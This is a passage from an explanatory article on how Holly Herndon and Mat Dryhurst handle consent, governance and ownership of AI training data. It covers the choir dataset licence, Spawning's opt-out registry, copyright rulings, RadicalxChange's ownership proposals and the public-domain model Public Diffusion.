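A second poll, on how outsiders should be able to use the data, ran on Polis, software that shows people short statements and groups voters who answer alike. Two of the three groups opposed public sharing and commercial use, while the third was more relaxed. About 80% of voters accepted non-commercial use with credit, as long as users shared their results on the same terms. But only 37 of the hundreds of singers voted. Herndon had wondered on Klein's show how much people want to deal with the daily governance of their data, and the turnout suggests that most of the singers don't.

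The licence that Serpentine (2025) published follows the poll closely. People may use the recordings for non-commercial art, education, research or private purposes. They may not extract the soloists, and if they publish a model they must let others use it on similar non-commercial terms. Anyone who wants to use the data commercially must apply in writing, and Serpentine can refuse.

Serpentine licenses the data and decides on each application. According to New Exhibitions, Serpentine must keep to the terms the choirs set. The choirs therefore influence the rules, but the licence does not mention a vote for them on individual requests. Members of the public added their voices later, for example at SXSW London's *Holly Herndon Ai Choral Dataset Recording* (2025). They had to sign a rights agreement first and had no part in the earlier polls.

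The singers have some control over use, but it is less clear who gets paid. Their agreement covers compensation, though the amounts are not public. The standard licence rules out commercial use and mentions no fee, so any licensing income, which the singers might share, would have to come from separate commercial deals. There is no public record of such a deal.

They also have limited means of changing their minds. When a licence ends, the user must delete the recordings, but the text does not mention deleting models already trained on them. When Hans Ulrich Obrist, the Serpentine's artistic director, asked how the choirs would "co-own the work", Herndon replied that they would govern "the terms of the dataset's use", which leaves open who owns the models.

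Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training* acknowledges "the challenges of participatory decision-making and legal constraints". *The Call* needed a steward, several lawyers and an arts institution to look after the recordings of 15 choirs. Even so, it is Herndon and Dryhurst's best evidence that people will contribute to AI under rules they helped write.

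### From shares to the public domain

Herndon and Dryhurst regard these arrangements as part of their art, which they call *protocol art*. Herndon defined the term for Scientific American as creating "the rule set and conditions in which art is made". She told Klein that the model, the governance and the protocol of *The Call* were all the art. This approach has helped them get museums to pay for legal and technical experiments that a company might not fund. But a scheme for sharing income has to keep working for years after an exhibition of a few months has closed. Herndon recognises this tension, and told Bauman that it can be hard to know whether an idea is an art project or a company.

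Their next exhibition, *Starmirror*, dropped most of the administration. It ran at the KW Institute in Berlin from October 2025 to January 2026, and visitors could join call-and-response singing from a songbook based on the music of Hildegard of Bingen, the medieval abbess. The artists added recordings of the singing to their training data. The resulting AI choir debuted when the show moved to the K21 museum in Düsseldorf, according to Artdaily's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst transform K21 gallery* (2026).

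Dryhurst told Mackay that all the works in the show were in the public domain. He said that Public Diffusion, an image model that Spawning was working on, would be "owned by nobody and everybody". Visitors could use an app to photograph things missing from the model's training images. On consent, Dryhurst told Bauman that people who didn't want to be recorded could keep their mouths shut.

If the visitors' recordings are also in the public domain, a singer can refuse to contribute, but one who does contribute has no further control, income or vote. Nobody has to run elections or enforce a licence, and anyone can use the recordings, including a large AI company, which can keep the profit. Public-domain release is as consistent with the premise of collective intelligence as shared ownership is, but it means dropping the demand for compensation that Herndon had made a year earlier.

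In February 2026, Herndon and Dryhurst went to San Francisco for a residency on "what it means to make AI by the public for the public". They wrote in their statement for Villa Albertine's *Holly Herndon and Mathew Dryhurst* (2026) that they planned to ask companies and Stanford researchers how AI would make money, who would own it and what new institutions it would need.

### RadicalxChange's larger version

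RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) takes up the same questions for the biggest AI companies. The essay begins with an internal Anthropic memo from 2021, made public through a lawsuit over training data. The memo proposed giving people who supply data a share of the profits from the models they help train. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted the hope of proposing "the equilibrium solution at the start" and avoiding years of acrimony. This is similar to the idea, in Moore's episode, of setting a good precedent. No AI company has adopted the plan.

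RadicalxChange blames the market, where a company that pays for data is at a disadvantage to competitors that train on the same material for free. Antitrust law also discourages writers and musicians from bargaining as a group, so the essay asks for a legal exemption like the one the United States gave farm co-operatives in 1922. The exemption would address their weak position when bargaining with an AI company that already has copies of their work and can afford to wait. The choirs in *The Call* were in a stronger position because Herndon and Dryhurst needed them to sing, and they could have refused.

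The essay also suggests dividing the money among kinds of contributors according to the size of each source in the training data, and setting the total by measuring how much performance improves with more data. This takes less work than pricing every song, but Herndon's complaint about streaming applies here too. A formula that rewards measurable improvement in a general model could pay very little to someone who makes one strange and influential record.

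RadicalxChange's second proposal is for society as a whole to own part of AI, since everyone bears its risks. The essay warns against giving shares to individuals. When Russia gave out shares in state companies in the 1990s, well-connected buyers acquired them cheaply within weeks. The essay instead proposes a collective fund or trust that cannot easily sell its stake. Herndon's decision not to sell Holly+ tokens to the public guarded against the same problem on a smaller scale.

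The essay considers *partial common ownership* as a way to stop the owner of a powerful model from leaving it unused. A company names a price for its model, pays a regular fee based on that price and must sell to any authorised buyer who offers that amount. Suppose the fee is 5% a year and the company thinks its model is worth 10 billion euros. Naming that price would cost it 500 million euros a year. Naming 4 billion would save it 300 million a year, but a buyer could then take the model for less than half of what the company thinks it is worth. In another version, a public trust keeps the model and safety-approved operators compete for the licence to run it.

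RadicalxChange itself raises the best objection, which is that the operator willing to pay the most for a model is the one that expects to make the most money from it, and the public may want to prevent that use. RadicalxChange answers that the public could first decide democratically which uses to allow. But it also reports a worry that people who receive income from AI might stop objecting to what it does, in which case sharing the income would make voting a less effective check on AI.

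## Consent for training data and the case for open models

The choirs in *The Call* knew they were singing for a model, and Holly+ learned from Herndon's own voice, but nobody had asked the people whose pictures trained the image generators that became popular in 2022. Herndon and Dryhurst wrote about those generators that year in *Infinite Images and the Latent Camera*. Dryhurst recalled to Bauman that the essay compared them to early photography. Critics had said that a photograph only records what is in front of the camera and so cannot have the aura of a painting. Pictorialist photographers then found ways to be subjective with a camera, such as through lighting.

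*Latent space* is the compressed map of visual patterns that a model builds from its training images. A user writing a prompt chooses a point on that map, roughly as a photographer chooses where to point the lens. The comparison is a good argument for treating the user as an author, but it is a weaker answer to the people whose pictures trained the model, because a photographer doesn't make a landscape photograph out of other people's photographs.

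Herndon and Dryhurst use the word *spawning* for making new media with a model trained on existing media. A musician who samples a record copies a piece of it, which the owner can recognise and charge for. But a spawned image may contain no recognisable piece of any one picture, so if artists are to have a say, they need it before training starts.

Mostaque's company, Stability AI, released Stable Diffusion two weeks after his August 2022 episode. *Open Source AI and Stable Diffusion with Emad Mostaque* (Herndon and Dryhurst, 2022), the notes to that episode, lists his plans for open-source AI and the question of how artists might adapt. Stable Diffusion was an *open model*, meaning anyone could download its learned parameters, run it and adapt it. Late that year Mostaque told Sam Charrington, host of the TWIML AI podcast, that letting one company control such models was "bad business" and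 unethical. He said Stability AI and its partners had turned two billion captioned images, about 100,000 gigabytes, into a two-gigabyte file that runs on a laptop.

The images came from LAION-5B, a public list compiled by a German non-profit, so outsiders could look through it. OpenAI, by contrast, kept DALL-E's training data private. The couple's answer to the problem of consent depended on the public being able to look through the training data.

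### From search to opt-out

Herndon and Dryhurst founded the company Spawning with the programmer Jordan Meyer and others. In September 2022, Spawning launched the site Have I Been Trained. Users type in a name or upload a photo, and the site shows close matches among LAION-5B's 5.8 billion images, as GovTech's *Have your photos been used to train an AI?* explains.

LAION-5B is a table of image web addresses and captions, not the images themselves, so the site follows the addresses to display the pictures. Artists who find their work can add its address to Spawning's Do Not Train Registry, register a whole domain, or use a browser extension. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* describes how developers should apply these opt-outs. When a developer downloads the images before training, a free software package called datadiligence checks the addresses against the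 registry and against opt-outs that people have made by other means, and the developer leaves out the opted-out images.

Websites could already turn away search engines with a file called robots.txt. But crawlers read that file when they map the web, and the programs that later download images for training go directly to the image files. Many artists also have work on sites they don't control. Spawning's *ai.txt* therefore proposed a second file for software to read when it downloads the images.

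The system identifies pictures by their web addresses, so an illustrator whose drawing appears on her portfolio, in a shop and on a fan's blog has to register three addresses. If she misses the blog, a developer who honours every request can still train on the drawing.

Stability AI agreed to take part in December 2022. MIT Technology Review's *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion* (2022) presents the decision as a response to the public argument over training. A few months later, Herndon and Dryhurst announced 78 million opt-outs and called them a precedent for "consenting AI", as quoted in HOLO's *78 Million Artworks Removed from AI Training, Artist-Activist Group Says*.

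Individual artists had made very few of the opt-out requests Spawning collected. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) attributes just over 40,000 to people using Spawning's site, about one in 2,000. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock, which also sells images to AI companies. A firm like that may opt out more to secure payment than to rule out training. The 80 million artworks were about 1.4% of the LAION-5B dataset.

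*Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the registry covered about two billion addresses by October 2024. Whole-domain requests probably explain much of the growth. CC3M is an older set of about three million captioned web images. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, checked it and found that people had opted out 25.4% of its addresses.

Spawning names two partners, Hugging Face and Stability AI. In early 2024 Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* announced that Stability AI had removed registered images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Cascade.

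Much less of this was working by 2026. That spring, datalicenses.pages.dev's *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* listed Have I Been Trained as under maintenance. The directory's latest entry for the registry was from September 2025, and its latest for the developers' package was from October 2024. The package is still available, but it is only useful if the registry is up to date. The press-standards body IPTC found an ai.txt file on 4 of 502 publishers' sites (*/ai.txt*).

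### Objections to opting out

Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who sued Stability AI in 2023, objects that an opt-out system enrols every artist by default and leaves them to opt out. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* adds that artists have to register on a website and hand over more data to leave a dataset they never meant to join. The 40,000 individual requests support these objections. Most artists had probably never heard of the registry, and a developer can't tell whether an artist who hasn't opted out agrees to the use of their work or doesn't know they can refuse.

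Spawning's reply is that a single registry saves work for both artists and developers. If every AI company runs its own form, artists have to fill in all of them, and small developers can't keep track of everyone's wishes. Spawning also offered an opt-in for artists who wanted to contribute, as Mostaque pointed out in VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3*. The practical argument makes a good case for one registry over twenty, but that registry could just as easily list the people who have said yes.

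Ed Newton-Rex's main objection to opt-outs is that artists can't use them for copies of their pictures that other people have posted without telling them. Spawning concedes that there is no effective way to register a picture wherever it appears. Newton-Rex left Stability AI in 2023 over its use of copyrighted work and went on to found Fairly Trained, which certifies models whose developers have licensed their data.

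Opting out also comes too late for finished models. Anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion in 2022 can still run it, even though some artists whose pictures it was trained on have since opted out. The openness that let artists search the training data also makes it impossible to recall the model. Spawning promises only that developers can respect an artist's change of mind the next time they train a model.

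Even an early opt-out may not protect an artist's style. The Decoder expected that Stable Diffusion 3 might no longer be able to reproduce some artists' styles. But in 2026 David Gifford and Zheng Dai of MIT found that image models can imitate an artist even when the training set omits that artist's work, an effect they call "attribution decay", according to MIT News' *Does generative AI actually copy artists?*. Yavuz (2026) writes in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* that it may therefore be very hard to tie a generated image to any particular source. An opt-out can keep a developer from using an artist's pictures, but the model's images may still compete with that artist's work. The finding also poses a problem for schemes that pay contributors according to their influence on each result.

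The registry's founders made art with AI, had welcomed Mostaque on their podcast and counted his company as a partner. Stability AI got credit for respecting artists while giving up a small share of its data. Spawning's defence is that it provided the service for free, and developers were unlikely to install software from people who wanted them to stop training. The founders' close ties to Stability AI probably got the requests honoured. But the evidence that Stability AI removed the images is an announcement by its own partner, and it is unclear whether anyone independent checked.

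### What the law requires

No law obliged Stability AI to use Spawning's registry, and in 2023 lawyers disagreed about whether the company needed permission. That May, the hosts discussed this with Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex. His paper *A Scanner Darkly* treats inputs and outputs separately. Developers copy works to train a model, which may infringe copyright unless an exception applies. Whether a generated picture infringes depends on how closely it resembles a protected work and whether it derives from that work. A style alone is not protected. So a company could break the law by training a model that never produces an infringing picture, or train a model lawfully and still be liable for an infringing picture it produces.

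American companies relied on *fair use*, a copyright exception that courts apply case by case. The EU had a more specific rule in its 2019 copyright directive. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions analyse any work they can lawfully access. Article 4 lets everyone else do so unless the rightholder has "expressly" reserved the right "in an appropriate manner", such as a machine-readable notice for work online. Spawning presented its registry as a way to make that reservation. The wording is open to dispute, and *A Thousand Times No* (2025), an article on how opt-out works in practice, discusses what "expressly" means and who the rightholders are.

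Courts and the EU have since settled parts of this. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them. One also held that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated copies, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. That November the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion is not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it does not store them. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as copying. In December an appeals court in Hamburg ruled that LAION had lawfully copied a photographer's picture while compiling its list, partly because the website's written ban was not machine-readable. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting machine-readable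 opt-outs. Companies in the EU may therefore train on published work unless its owner opts out, and an opt-out that is not machine-readable may not count.

Choosing an opt-out format is difficult. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* counts at least ten ways for publishers to refuse, and its March 2026 guidance recommends thirteen techniques. A study for the European Commission found the existing methods "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented" and often ineffective, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The study also examined an EU-wide registry, which would be much like Spawning's but publicly run. It would not depend on one start-up for maintenance, but it would still have to deal with copies.

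### A model without unlicensed work

Spawning also tried to build a model that could be trained without anyone's permission. Spawning's *Announcing Source.Plus* argues that the most conscientious developers and the artists most affected by AI were avoiding it because of its copyrighted training data. The company responded with Public Domain 12M, a set of 12.4 million images that are out of copyright or whose makers have waived all their rights.

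Meyer and colleagues started with about 38 million images. Museums, libraries and archives supplied 23.1 million, Wikimedia Commons 11.3 million and the wildlife site iNaturalist 3.2 million. The team filtered out many scans of text, duplicates and very small files, then scored the remaining images for attractiveness with a model trained on human ratings and dropped the lower half. None of the images appeared in the opt-out registry. Users can flag a picture for any reason, which hides it until someone reviews it, and Spawning replaces rejected pictures with similar ones. Open Future's *PD12M* praised the project for being open about its sources.

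Spawning prepared the set with models that had learned from unlicensed copyrighted pictures, though this did not add any such pictures to the set. Spawning used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to sort the images. Mostaque had told Charrington that Stability AI replaced CLIP in its own system because nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in CLIP's training data. A Microsoft model trained partly on web images wrote the captions. Spawning removed the names of recent artists from the captions so that the new model would not learn to associate a living painter with older work in a similar style.

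Meyer and Padgett discussed Public Diffusion, the model trained on this material, with their colleague Exline in *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion* in late 2024, when the model was only partly trained. Meyer thought it could match any model on subjects it had learned, but it had not learned many. He had found about ten pictures of corgis in the data, and he cited research suggesting that a model needs around 600 pictures to learn a concept well. Digitised public-domain pictures are also disproportionately Western and old.

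Meyer's remedy was *fine-tuning*, training a finished model further on a small set of chosen pictures. A group of anime artists could pool 600 drawings, own the resulting version and sell subscriptions to it. Artists would choose whether to take part and would earn an income, but they would have to find subscribers in a market full of cheap general-purpose generators.

Public Diffusion's dataset had grown to 40 million images by the time the couple showed the model in Berlin a year later, according to the booklet for KW Institute for Contemporary Art's *Starmirror* (2025). Meyer had hoped to release the model publicly in 2025, but in June 2026 Spawning's Hugging Face page had five datasets and no public models.

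Public Diffusion therefore can't show much yet about how well such models work, since the evidence is mainly its makers' judgement and the pictures they chose to share. *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan et al., 2024) provides a better test. Gokaslan et al. trained models on roughly 70 million images with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on certain conditions. In human evaluations, their largest model was comparable to Stable Diffusion 2, although the training set was less than 3% of the size of LAION's. So an image model can be useful, at least by 2022 standards, without billions of scraped pictures. But many Creative Commons licences require credit, and Meyer and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a generated image could give it. Meyer also found that CommonCanvas's photographs looked washed out.

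### Copyright, slop and a few companies

Dryhurst has discussed these questions twice on The Culture Journalist, a podcast about culture and online platforms. In October 2022 he discussed whether AI is good or bad for art. In a later episode, "Opinionated software", he talked about what running Spawning had taught him about the limits of the copyright debate.

His main worry now is that copyright could concentrate power. He told Sleek that many people who fear authoritarian AI also support copyright rules under which "only a handful of companies" could train or deploy models. He calls this a contradiction. If developers had to buy a licence for every work, Google could afford it but a university or a group of artists could not. Open models matter to him for the same reason. A company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, or change its terms.

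That is a serious objection to compulsory licensing, but a few companies already dominate AI after years of training models largely without licences. Looser copyright would help small developers only if they could also pay for the computing power to train models, and the first Stable Diffusion existed because Stability AI paid for its training. Besides open models, Dryhurst wants governments that understand the technology well enough to hold companies to account. He complains of meeting politicians who don't know what a transformer is (the design behind most current language models). Independence from large AI companies is hard even for Dryhurst, who reads research papers with the help of GPT or Claude, both from companies whose power he thinks carries risks.

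He defines *slop*, the usual insult for worthless AI output, as "the media that attention networks prompt humans to make". By this definition, people have been making slop by hand on Instagram for years. He thinks AI could even help people escape the attention economy, and cites the document in which Anthropic tells its model Claude not to keep users talking longer than necessary. The definition helps explain why people make slop but leaves out how much they make. A person writing for Instagram's algorithm might make a few posts a day, while someone with an AI generator can make thousands.

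The Culture Journalist's hosts and Dryhurst argue that banning all AI-generated art and music is impractical and bad for artists. A platform would have to decide, for instance, whether a song that a person wrote and performed becomes AI music when Holly+ changes the voice. Labeling AI-generated work instead of banning it would avoid that harm to artists like Herndon, but it wouldn't help musicians who object to the training itself.

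Dryhurst told Bauman that he long resisted the word "creator" as unserious, but now likes it because it puts artists, scientists and engineers on the same level. His support for open models, however, goes back ten years, he says. His emphasis on consent has shifted, though he has not announced a reversal. In 2023 he and Herndon were celebrating works withheld from training, and by 2026 he was warning about the effects of strict copyright. The two positions are compatible, since an opt-out costs a small developer far less than a licence for every picture.

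The couple's book *All Media is Training Data* argues that anything people record or publish can teach a model, whatever they made it for. Herndon quoted one of its taglines to Bauman, "Don't confuse the media for the art", and Dryhurst told Sleek that single images and songs lose much of their value when machines can make endless numbers of them. He would rather design the models and rules that produce them. The book also makes a proposal about credit, which Dryhurst explained to Bauman by saying that record sleeves had room for one big name, but a model can include the names of everyone who contributed. The book's title is hard to dispute as a description of what is technically possible, but a Do Not Train Registry makes sense only if some media should not be training data. An illustrator who makes a living selling single images may also not want to design models and rules instead.

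Many artists reject generative AI altogether. Meyer told Exline that the art schools Spawning talks to say most of their students want nothing to do with it. Paste Magazine's *SZA, Kenny Beats speak out against their catalogs being used* reports that the singer and the producer objected in 2026 after using a tool that reveals which songs trained AI music generators. Have I Been Trained had done the same for images. Dryhurst sees less hostility than the headlines suggest, and told Sleek that thousands of people came to *Starmirror* in Berlin and perhaps two or three raised concerns. But those visitors could decide whether to sing, whereas SZA learned that her songs had been used only after the training was over.
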